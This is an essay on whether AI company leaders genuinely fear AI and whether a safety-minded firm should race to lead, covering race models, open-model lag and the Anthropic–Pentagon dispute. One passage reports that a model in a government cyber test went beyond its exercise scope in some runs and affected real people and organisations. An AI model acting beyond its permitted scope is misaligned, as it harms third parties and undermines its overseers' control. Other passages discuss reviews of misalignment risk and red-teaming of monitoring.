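In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Amodei published his call to slow down within days, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis said they agreed. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) describes the argument that followed over whether the four men meant it.

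Many people thought the leaders did not mean their warnings. *Don't Fear AI—Fear the CEOs Behind the Curtain* (Common Dreams, 2026) calls the talk of human extinction a distraction that helps companies get favourable regulation. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) sorts the accusations into three kinds. One is that the warnings are advertising, because an AI able to kill everyone must also be able to handle a business's paperwork. Another is that they draw attention away from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular is that companies are seeking regulatory capture, meaning regulation that works to their own advantage. According to this accusation, if AI is considered too dangerous for most people to build, governments may allow only a few large, well-connected companies to build it.

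The last accusation is economically plausible, because a rule that requires expensive testing costs a small company proportionally more than a large one. But a company can gain from a rule that is also needed. The economist Bruce Yandle made this point in 1983 about laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because they could sell more. The bootleggers' profits did not prove the Baptists wrong. In AI, the same person may support a rule on principle and also profit from it.

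Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has long written about AI risk, says that all three stories are clearly false. His first argument is that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites Katja Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent, at 10% or higher. He also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on deep learning and now spend much of their time warning about AI. People worried about AI may be more likely to answer the survey, and Hinton worked at Google for years before he resigned in 2023. Even so, a marketing campaign could hardly have produced this much agreement among people the companies do not pay.

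Alexander also argues that the leaders were worried before they had anything to sell. In October 2013 Amodei, who did not then work in technology, took part in a recorded debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to keep superintelligence from destroying humanity. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley told *The New Yorker* that Brockman kept asking how to raise more money and win.

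His remaining argument is that such a plot would be very stupid. A company that says its product might kill everyone does give governments a reason to shut it down, so the warning would be an odd sales tactic.

Together these arguments convincingly answer the charge that the leaders invented their fear as marketing. They were already expressing it in 2013, before there was a company to market.

### Sincere and still biased

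The reply is much weaker against a milder charge, that the leaders mean what they say but their interests have influenced what they believe. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues showed how this can happen in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They had pairs of people negotiate a settlement in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, and paid them for accurately guessing what a real judge had awarded. When people learned their side before reading the evidence, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Nobody had to lie for this to happen, because knowing their side first changed how people read the evidence, even though they were paid to read it accurately.

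Amodei and Altman came to fear AI before they had companies, much like the negotiators who read the evidence first. This is a good reason to trust that their fear is honest. But the argument for control also depends on several other beliefs, including that nobody can stop AI and that their own company would be safer than its rivals. They weighed most of the evidence for those beliefs when they already knew which side they were on. Altman argued for beating Google in the same May 2015 email in which he proposed a new AI project. Amodei hoped in 2017 that companies would cooperate, and four years later he co-founded a competitor. He may have had good reasons to change his mind, but his statements from 2013 aren't evidence of them.

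The unaffiliated experts also support only part of the leaders' case. Their agreement is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it isn't evidence that someone who fears AI should lead a company that builds it. Several of the people Alexander names share the fear but drew the opposite conclusion about what to do. Coxon left Anthropic, and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and started a nonprofit to warn about AI.

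People's interests can also bias them towards calm. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Running that company does not prove him wrong, just as Anthropic's revenue does not prove Amodei wrong. Samrat X and Sharma say they believe both that AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may kill everyone.

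Money is the easier motive to test, because people can give it up. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Amodei wrote in his January essay that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Altman told the United States Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it. These facts weaken greed as an explanation, but they don't count against the wish to decide, which Altman came close to admitting when he said he loved the job.

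The wish to decide would show most clearly if an equally careful rival took the lead. A leader who cared only about safety would lose nothing and might be relieved to stop racing. The principals in Zurich were in a similar position when giving up the right to choose would have earned them more, and they usually kept it.

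## What the person in charge can change

A leader who enjoys being in charge may still do a lot of good. In the worked example, cutting the rival's risk, *r*, by one percentage point lowers the overall risk by 0.7 points. Cutting the newcomer's own risk, *m*, by one point lowers it by only 0.3, because the newcomer's product matters only if the newcomer wins. A company that will probably not finish first can do more good by reducing its competitors' risk than by reducing its own.

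Amodei's November essay, his fullest statement of the case, argues that a developer can affect both the risk from its own models and the practices of the wider industry. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon, for example, depends on the developer's safeguards and testing. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well it can see what is happening inside the model, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. A careful company can then improve the whole industry through a "race to the top", in which other companies adopt the safety methods it publishes and match the practices that attract recruits and sometimes customers. Amodei adds that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. The race to the top does not, by itself, give a company a reason to win.

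### Admiral Rickover's reactors

Hyman Rickover is probably the best historical example of one person making a dangerous technology safer. He ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme from 1949 to 1982. Its first submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955. By the time he left, the navy had more than a hundred nuclear submarines. None of them had an accident that damaged the reactor core and released radioactivity. The Soviet navy, which built its reactors in a hurry, had several. A cooling failure on one submarine in 1961 killed eight crew members within weeks, and a reactor accident on another in 1968 killed nine.

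The United States lost two nuclear submarines at sea in the 1960s, with 228 people aboard. Investigators did not blame a reactor accident for either loss, although the reactor of one, the *Thresher*, probably shut down during the emergency and left the crew without enough power to surface.

Rickover held posts in both the navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, which made it hard for either to overrule him. He interviewed the programme's officers himself, stationed his own representatives in contractors' plants, and had captains write to him directly about problems. When the sodium-cooled reactor in the navy's second nuclear submarine gave trouble, he abandoned the design and had the navy replace the reactor with a water-cooled one.

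An AI company would find much of this hard to copy. Rickover had 33 years and a customer that could not go elsewhere. When the navy passed him over for promotion, supporters in Congress saved his career. Engineers also understood fairly well how a reactor could fail, whereas AI developers often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of its Mythos 5 model by the British government's AI Security Institute. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The testers had given it internet access and switched off the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models, so this rate does not apply to ordinary use. But developers control training more directly than any other part of safety, and a company that works hard at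 it still produced a model that behaved this way.

Rickover controlled the reactors but had no say in what the navy did with the ships, some of which carried nuclear missiles from 1960. In January 1982, days before the government forced him to retire, he told a congressional committee that he thought the human race was going to wreck itself. He called nuclear-powered ships "a necessary evil" and said, "I would sink them all." He said he was not proud of the part he had played but had thought it necessary for the country's safety.

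His career strongly supports the premise that the builder affects how dangerous a technology is, but it gives less support to the rest of the argument for control. He greatly reduced *m*, but his work in American shipyards did not make Soviet reactors safer, and his authority over the machinery did not ease his doubts about whether anyone should have it.

### How long a lead lasts

A company that is ahead could also spend the time on safety. How much time it has depends on who is behind it.

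The most dangerous followers may be open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and strip of safeguards. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each major open model's score a publicly available closed model had first matched it. On 3 December the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when the model was released a month earlier, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

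Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of task a model can complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. By this estimate, the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so their lead lets them handle tasks about 1.74 times as long, a useful advantage but hardly a commanding one. Open models have been doubling faster, every 3.9 months, and would catch up in about eleven months if both trends held. Raschka's figures give less reason to expect that, since the gap at release has varied between roughly two and six months since 2024 without clearly shrinking.

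The lead is even shorter among closed models. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google announced at the end of October but had not yet released to the public, topped an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Five weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the publicly available models in Raschka's comparison. The two rankings use different scales, and companies have stronger unreleased models, so nobody outside the companies knows the true order. But no company seems able to count on leading for more than a few weeks or months.

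Recent safety work gives some idea of what fits into a lead of 93 days. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and companies' claims about them, reports that one of its staff spent three weeks trying to break part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic published its assessment of the Mythos 5 incident 80 days after the institute first reported it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, explains in detail why the company thinks the models it had on 15 July were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's first review of that report appeared 97 days after 15 July, on 20 October, so a 93-day lead that began on 15 July would have ended before the review was ready.

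Three months is long enough to find and repair particular faults, or to write a safety case and have outsiders check it about once, but probably not to solve a research problem that people have worked on for years. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies test for bad behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on the tests. A company would therefore struggle to know whether it had used the three months well.

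A company that plans to use its lead to slow down would also have to know when to do so, because the lead is gone once used. The best time is just before a dangerous threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A developer can therefore pass the point at which it meant to slow down without being sure that it has.

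Companies sometimes slow down. Cotra notes that after a series of incidents in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, to improve safety. These reports are better evidence than a promise, but it is harder to establish how much time the companies gave up, and people inside have doubted that it is enough. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. He wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would harm them too much.

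### Practices that rivals copy

Amodei's main evidence for the race to the top comes from hiring. He says many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

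This mechanism is believable, but his essay does not name a practice that spread this way or a company that adopted one. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry closely, likes the idea. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite whatever practice Anthropic values, giving other companies a false impression of what recruits care about.

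Safety frameworks are easier to check because companies publish them. A framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic was the first frontier company to publish one:

| Date | Company | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Britain was preparing a summit on AI safety for November |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | The summit had taken place a month earlier |
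| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Sixteen companies promised frameworks at a summit in Seoul four days later |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (a draft) | The Seoul promise fell due at a summit in Paris that month |

The order is consistent with others copying Anthropic, but there are at least two other explanations. The companies may have had a common source in METR, then part of another nonprofit, which had developed the idea of such policies, helped Anthropic with its own and was promoting them to the industry. They may also have been responding to government pressure. Before the British summit, ministers asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and four companies published frameworks in the month their Seoul promise fell due, which suggests that the deadline influenced them more than Anthropic's example did.

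Anthropic's framework is more likely to have directly influenced OpenAI's, which followed three months later, than any other. Anthropic may also have influenced the later ones indirectly, since governments find it easier to ask for something when a company has already done it. Anthropic probably brought the practice forward and helped shape it, while METR and several governments did much to spread it. Some kind of framework would likely have appeared without Anthropic, though perhaps later and with less in it.

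Published risk assessments seem to have spread faster. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger that the company's own models might act against human interests, and Anthropic released METR's review with it. By February 2026, only four months later, Google, Meta and OpenAI had joined Anthropic in a pilot assessment of similar risks, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But METR organised that assessment, and it had already reviewed some of OpenAI's testing methods before Anthropic's report came out.

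The company setting the example did not need to be ahead in either case. When Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest model on the market. Amodei accepts in a footnote that the race to the top works to some extent from behind. But in October 2026 he wrote that he had learned repeatedly that it was "hugely more effective" at the frontier. He may be right, since a struggling company's habits attract little interest. Still, the strategy's most visible success so far is evidence for being a serious competitor, which requires much less than leading.

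If the race to the top fully succeeded, it would remove the safety reason for leading. In the worked example, a rival that copied all of the newcomer's safety practices would cut its risk from 20% to the newcomer's 10%. The overall risk, before counting any effect of the race, would then be 10% whoever won, and the newcomer could let the rival go first.

Rickover's navy is a less encouraging precedent for the spread of good practice. His type of reactor became the most common one in civilian power stations around the world, but the navy's discipline spread much more slowly. Several of the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had served in the nuclear navy, yet the reactor there partly melted down in 1979. American utilities had admired the navy's record for years, but only after the accident frightened them all did they set up a joint institute to enforce similarly high standards,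 with the first captain of the *Nautilus* in charge.

### Whether the standard is good enough

Copying another company's safety practices helps only as much as those practices work. The most useful evidence on this is METR's October review of a risk report by Anthropic, which many regard as the most careful of the leading companies. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered whether Anthropic had shown that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or to how it had trained the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would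 detect a higher risk if there were one.

Most of the observed safety would therefore disappear as the models improved. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. A rival that copied Anthropic's methods would get a careful document and possibly a false sense of security.

The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and expected later reviews to have better access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither, which counts in the company's favour. Criticism also seems to change things, so an inadequate practice can improve if outsiders keep criticising it publicly. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion on automated research, and expected the company to revise the public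 version.

Commercial rivalry limits how much a company can publish about risks. Amodei says detailed public analysis of risks is one of the ways a careful company helps everyone. METR could share its overall conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it means that the better a company's evidence about how fast AI is speeding up research, the less of it the company can safely publish.

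Mowshowitz goes further than METR. He thinks Amodei has to believe that competent management and moderate caution can make AI acceptably safe, because otherwise the strategy makes no sense. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers Anthropic's "top" to be "still woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He also argues that because Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence, it encourages others to copy its speed along with its precautions.

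Copying "inadequate" practices could still be valuable. If it took the rival's risk from 20% to 18%, the overall risk in the worked example would fall by 1.4 percentage points, and reducing the chance of a catastrophe by that much would be worth a great deal of money and effort. But Anthropic's net contribution would be that reduction minus whatever risk its presence adds by making others hurry. Mowshowitz's objection is strongest if no company's current practices address the remaining problem, because copying would then reduce *r* very little.

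A company can also weaken the example it sets for competitors that look to it for best practice. In 2026 Anthropic replaced its framework with a version that no longer commits it to slow down or stop on its own when it cannot give enough assurance of safety. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the change in a list of the company's failings. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility.

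### A voice with governments

In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed things Anthropic had done for safety to its own disadvantage, including putting strong safeguards against biological misuse in place, delaying the release of Mythos, and supporting California's SB 53. The law, signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks. It makes this previously voluntary practice much harder to abandon quietly, and it also applies to companies that would never have chosen to follow a rival's example.

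Amodei wrote that Anthropic had played a key role in SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. But a state senator wrote the bill, and advocacy groups campaigned for it well before Anthropic publicly endorsed it, only days before the final vote. The endorsement probably helped, because it came from a company that would have to obey the law and so undercut the claim that nobody in the industry could accept it. A company can also use such influence to weaken state laws. Calvin's list included a draft bill that Anthropic gave to Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled that better.

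Someone can get a government's attention without being a leading developer, as Einstein's letter to Roosevelt showed. But a leading developer also has something governments want to buy, and in 2026 Anthropic learned how much bargaining power that gave it.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses of Claude: lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the court's opinion to describe what happened next. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow any lawful use. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him three days to agree. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information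 officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

The Pentagon gave reasons besides the refusal. Anthropic could change the model's safeguards and weights, and one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. An official wrote that this raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

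On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Even without a kill switch, Anthropic influences how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using an old version for ever. The court therefore saw a security risk in the same power that, on Amodei's account, makes it matter who builds AI. That power lets a developer train a model to refuse an army's requests as well as dangerous ones.

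The case is good evidence that Anthropic will keep to a limit even when doing so is expensive, which bears on whether a leader stays willing to steer the technology. It is weaker evidence that keeping to the limit changes what happens. Anthropic kept its two prohibitions, but the Pentagon set out to replace Claude with products from suppliers that would accept its terms, so the prohibitions now apply to a model the Pentagon no longer wants. At most, the refusal made autonomous weapons and surveillance a public question and delayed the Pentagon somewhat.

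The legal position could still change. In August a federal court in California set aside a separate designation of Anthropic under a narrower law. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

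Even if Anthropic won, the Pentagon could still buy from another company. A win would matter more to the next developer that wants to set limits. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

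## What one more competitor does to the race

A company that improves its rivals' safety practices may also make them hurry. This race effect is *a* in the worked example, where it had to stay below 3 percentage points even when someone was certain to build the technology anyway. Nobody can measure *a* directly, but researchers have modeled it, and people who feared AI have founded at least five AI companies whose effects on the field are partly visible.

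### Giving up safety to win

The usual starting point is a short paper from Oxford. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined a race that works like this:

1. There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum called μ (mu).
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
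4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. All the teams dread a disaster equally, so none is reckless by temperament.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1, both know it, and *e* is 1. The weaker team loses nothing by dropping all its precautions, which would give it a score of 1.1. The stronger team can then stay ahead with a safety level of at most about 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. In general, the winner's safety level is its lead in capability divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* were 0.5, the winner's safety level would be 0.8 and the risk would be 20%.

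A third team with a capability of 1.3 would lose, but it would cut the winner's lead to 0.2 and raise the risk to 80%. A newcomer at 1.6 would win with a lead of 0.1 and a risk of 90%. A newcomer would make the race safer only if its capability were above 1.9, because its lead would then be larger than the old one.

The paper's formulas average over all the capabilities the teams might have. With μ at 2 and *e* at 1, they give these risks of disaster:

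| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk, but extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters much more than corner-cutting (a high μ) and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With μ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

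Reducing enmity never raises the risk. Halving *e* in the three-team row lowers the risks to 0%, 25% and 32%. To the authors' surprise, the race is safest when no team knows any capabilities, even its own. At maximum enmity, teams knowing only their own capability is at least as safe as teams knowing everyone's, but when *e* and μ are both low, full knowledge can be safer.

The model shows how people who all fear a disaster can still produce one. It cannot test the claim that a particular founder would be safer than a rival, because a newcomer in the model cannot be more careful by nature. It also predicts that people who distrust their rivals more, and so have a higher *e*, will give up more safety to win. OpenAI's founders thought that a victory for DeepMind might mean a dictatorship, which corresponds to an *e* close to 1, and others who accept the argument for control will tend to have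 a high *e* too.

### How much hurry each newcomer adds

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms split the same resources, they shift towards speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though the expected harm from achieving AGI exceeds the expected benefit. Asked why, Dziuda answered, "Because other firms are racing" (University of Chicago, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*). A firm that dropped out would still suffer a catastrophe caused by the others, so it may as well try to win.

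Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies how much AI companies rush. The model covers the period in which AI goes from automating AI engineering to surpassing top human experts at everything. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Finishing earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, while a catastrophe ruins everyone.

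| Companies | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The levels are not forecasts, because Gan fitted the model to the 75% in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The differences between the racing rows are more interesting because they come entirely from the race. Gan assumed that an extra company adds danger only by making the others go faster. Each company hurries because it counts only its share of the danger it creates but bears the full loss if a rival wins. With three companies, each would require 33 times as much added safety to justify another month's delay as it would under a common rule.

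In this model the third company adds 22 percentage points of risk, the fourth adds 6 and the fifth adds none, because the others are already going as fast as they can. This is a good argument for a careful latecomer, because *a* may be close to zero when everyone is already at top speed, and even a modest improvement in safety could then justify joining. But the result assumes that an extra company's models add no danger of their own. When Gan dropped that assumption, companies sometimes slowed down as more joined, but the total risk still rose with each addition in the cases calculated, because the number of dangerous systems grew.

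Speeding up also reduces the benefits of shared safety work. When Gan made safety research 25% more productive, the risk would have fallen from 75% to 63% if the companies had kept the same speed. They sped up instead, so it fell only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, the speedup cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain. If rivals behave this way, a company that publishes a better safety method lowers their risk by less than it would if they didn't speed up.

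In Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues' model, if one firm can convince the others that it will move cautiously, they slow down too, and a public project that puts safety before speed can improve the outcome. Gan finds a weaker response, with rivals slowing only part of the way. In both models, a competitor helps by going slowly, which will be hard for a company that believes it must stay at the frontier to have influence.

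### When fear makes people hurry, and when it restrains them

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that danger alone would not stop a race, however great it is. A developer compares deploying the technology first with letting a rival do so. If both developers are equally safe, a catastrophe is equally likely either way, so the damage it would cause drops out of the comparison. That leaves the value of winning and the cost of deploying.

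If the developer thinks it is safer than the rival, *D* comes back with the opposite effect from the one people would hope for. The advantage of going first becomes

(own chance of success × *V*) − *I* + *D* × (own chance of success − rival's chance of success).

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". Suppose a founder puts her own chance of avoiding catastrophe at 90% and her rival's at 80%. If a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, the premium is 10, and if it would do 1,000, the premium is 100. The more she fears the technology, the more reason she has to deploy it quickly. Her rival may make the same calculation with the percentages reversed, and then both will hurry.

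Tan's comparison assumes that the rival will deploy if the founder waits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, the firms always race. If it is moderate, they may either race or hold back together. If it is high enough, only holding back together remains an equilibrium. So a great danger can restrain competitors if each can see what the other is doing and respond.

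Concealment makes this harder. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms hide new capabilities until release, a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices, so cheating becomes more tempting. Their result differs from the 2013 finding that ignorance is safest because Armstrong's teams choose their safety once, so information only tells them how much safety they need to give up, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to keep a bargain. *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that information can increase or reduce danger even without a bargain, since overestimating a rival can make a developer neglect safety, while learning that it is far behind can persuade it to give up. Arthur Compton's belief in 1942 that Germany might be a year ahead is an example of such an overestimate.

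*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers a race between states, starting from the racers' own assumption that superintelligence would let its owner dominate every other country. If so, a rival has good reason to sabotage or even attack the project before it finishes, and losing control of such a system would be catastrophic for its builder too. The paper concludes that each state would prefer mutual restraint and should race only if it expects the other to race, as in Grace's game. It also shows how a government could persuade itself to build one. Suppose the government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If Chinese dominance counts as badly as human extinction, building looks safer. That conclusion depends on weighting the two outcomes equally, which is again an *e* of 1, and on China's 20% staying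 fixed whatever the government does, an assumption Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject.

Experiments with people give these models only limited support. In Fernández Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves brought a larger immediate payoff but raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, which affected only that player. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Exploratory analysis found that people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so, and that falling behind also tended to make them play unsafe. These results fit a race effect, but every game had two players and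 the harm was not shared, so the experiment could not show what effect a third competitor would have.

### Five companies and their reasons

Musk gave perhaps the plainest version of the case for joining when he launched xAI in July 2023. Hagy (2023), in *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing*, quotes him saying that AGI seemed certain to happen, so the choice was to "either be a spectator or a participant". The founders of four other companies had also voiced fears about AI:

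| Company | Founded | Mainly a response to | In a founder's or the company's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | No earlier company | AI is "my number 1 risk for this century" (Shane Legg, 2011) |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Google and DeepMind | "a leading research institution which can prioritize a good outcome for all" (launch announcement) |
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | "greatly reduce the risk, not just for the models built by our company" (Amodei, looking back in 2026) |
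| xAI | 2023 | OpenAI and Google | "As a spectator, one can't do much to influence the outcome" (Musk, in Hagy) |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | OpenAI | "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead" (launch announcement) |

DeepMind fits the argument for control least well, since it had no serious rival to head off. Its founders mainly wanted to solve intelligence and then use it to solve other problems. But worry about AI helped them raise money. They met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference run by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, which existed to warn about superintelligence. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", by helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

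Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and two years later DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". China would surely have taken up AI at some point, but DeepMind seems to have drawn its attention sooner.

OpenAI's effect is the easiest to see. It first pushed up pay. On the day it launched, Altman asked Musk to approve raises of $100,000 to $200,000 a year for everyone, because he had heard that DeepMind was about to make counter-offers. Then it sped up releases. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Google's management declared a "code red", and Google announced its own chatbot within ten weeks. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, said of Google, "I want people to know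 that we made them dance." Google merged its two AI laboratories the following April.

Anthropic added more money and another strong competitor to the race. In late 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in the company and Google up to $2 billion. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software from a programmer's command line. OpenAI released a similar tool in April and Google in June. Both may have been working on their tools already, so the timing is only weak evidence that they were responding to Claude Code.

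Musk registered xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In 2024 the company assembled a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days, and according to news reports, Altman worried that xAI would soon have more computing power than OpenAI. There is much less evidence about how Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, affected its rivals. It raised $1 billion within three months but released no product in its first year. If it hurried anyone, it was probably by competing for researchers and investors.

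Musk also said in 2023 that he did not want "a unipolar world where one company dominates in AI". That is a reason to want more competitors, whereas the argument for control is that the safest competitor should win. These goals can conflict, because competition that prevents a monopoly also shortens any company's lead.

The three latest companies also have ties to OpenAI, which Musk and Sutskever co-founded and where Amodei led research. OpenAI gave the three men experience and reputations that helped them raise money for competitors, and two of them had clashed with its leadership over control or safety before they left. A founder who estimates *a* in advance will probably think only of the company about to open. In OpenAI's case, the estimate should have included several more companies, though nobody could have named them in 2015.

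### What larger firms would have done

A fair reply is that most of this would have happened soon anyway. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Microsoft announced a language model with 17 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in February 2020, three months before OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Google demonstrated a capable chatbot called LaMDA in 2021, and Meta released a chatbot to the American public in August 2022, months before ChatGPT. On this view, OpenAI brought the boom forward by perhaps a year or two, and without OpenAI, a larger firm with less interest in safety would have started it.

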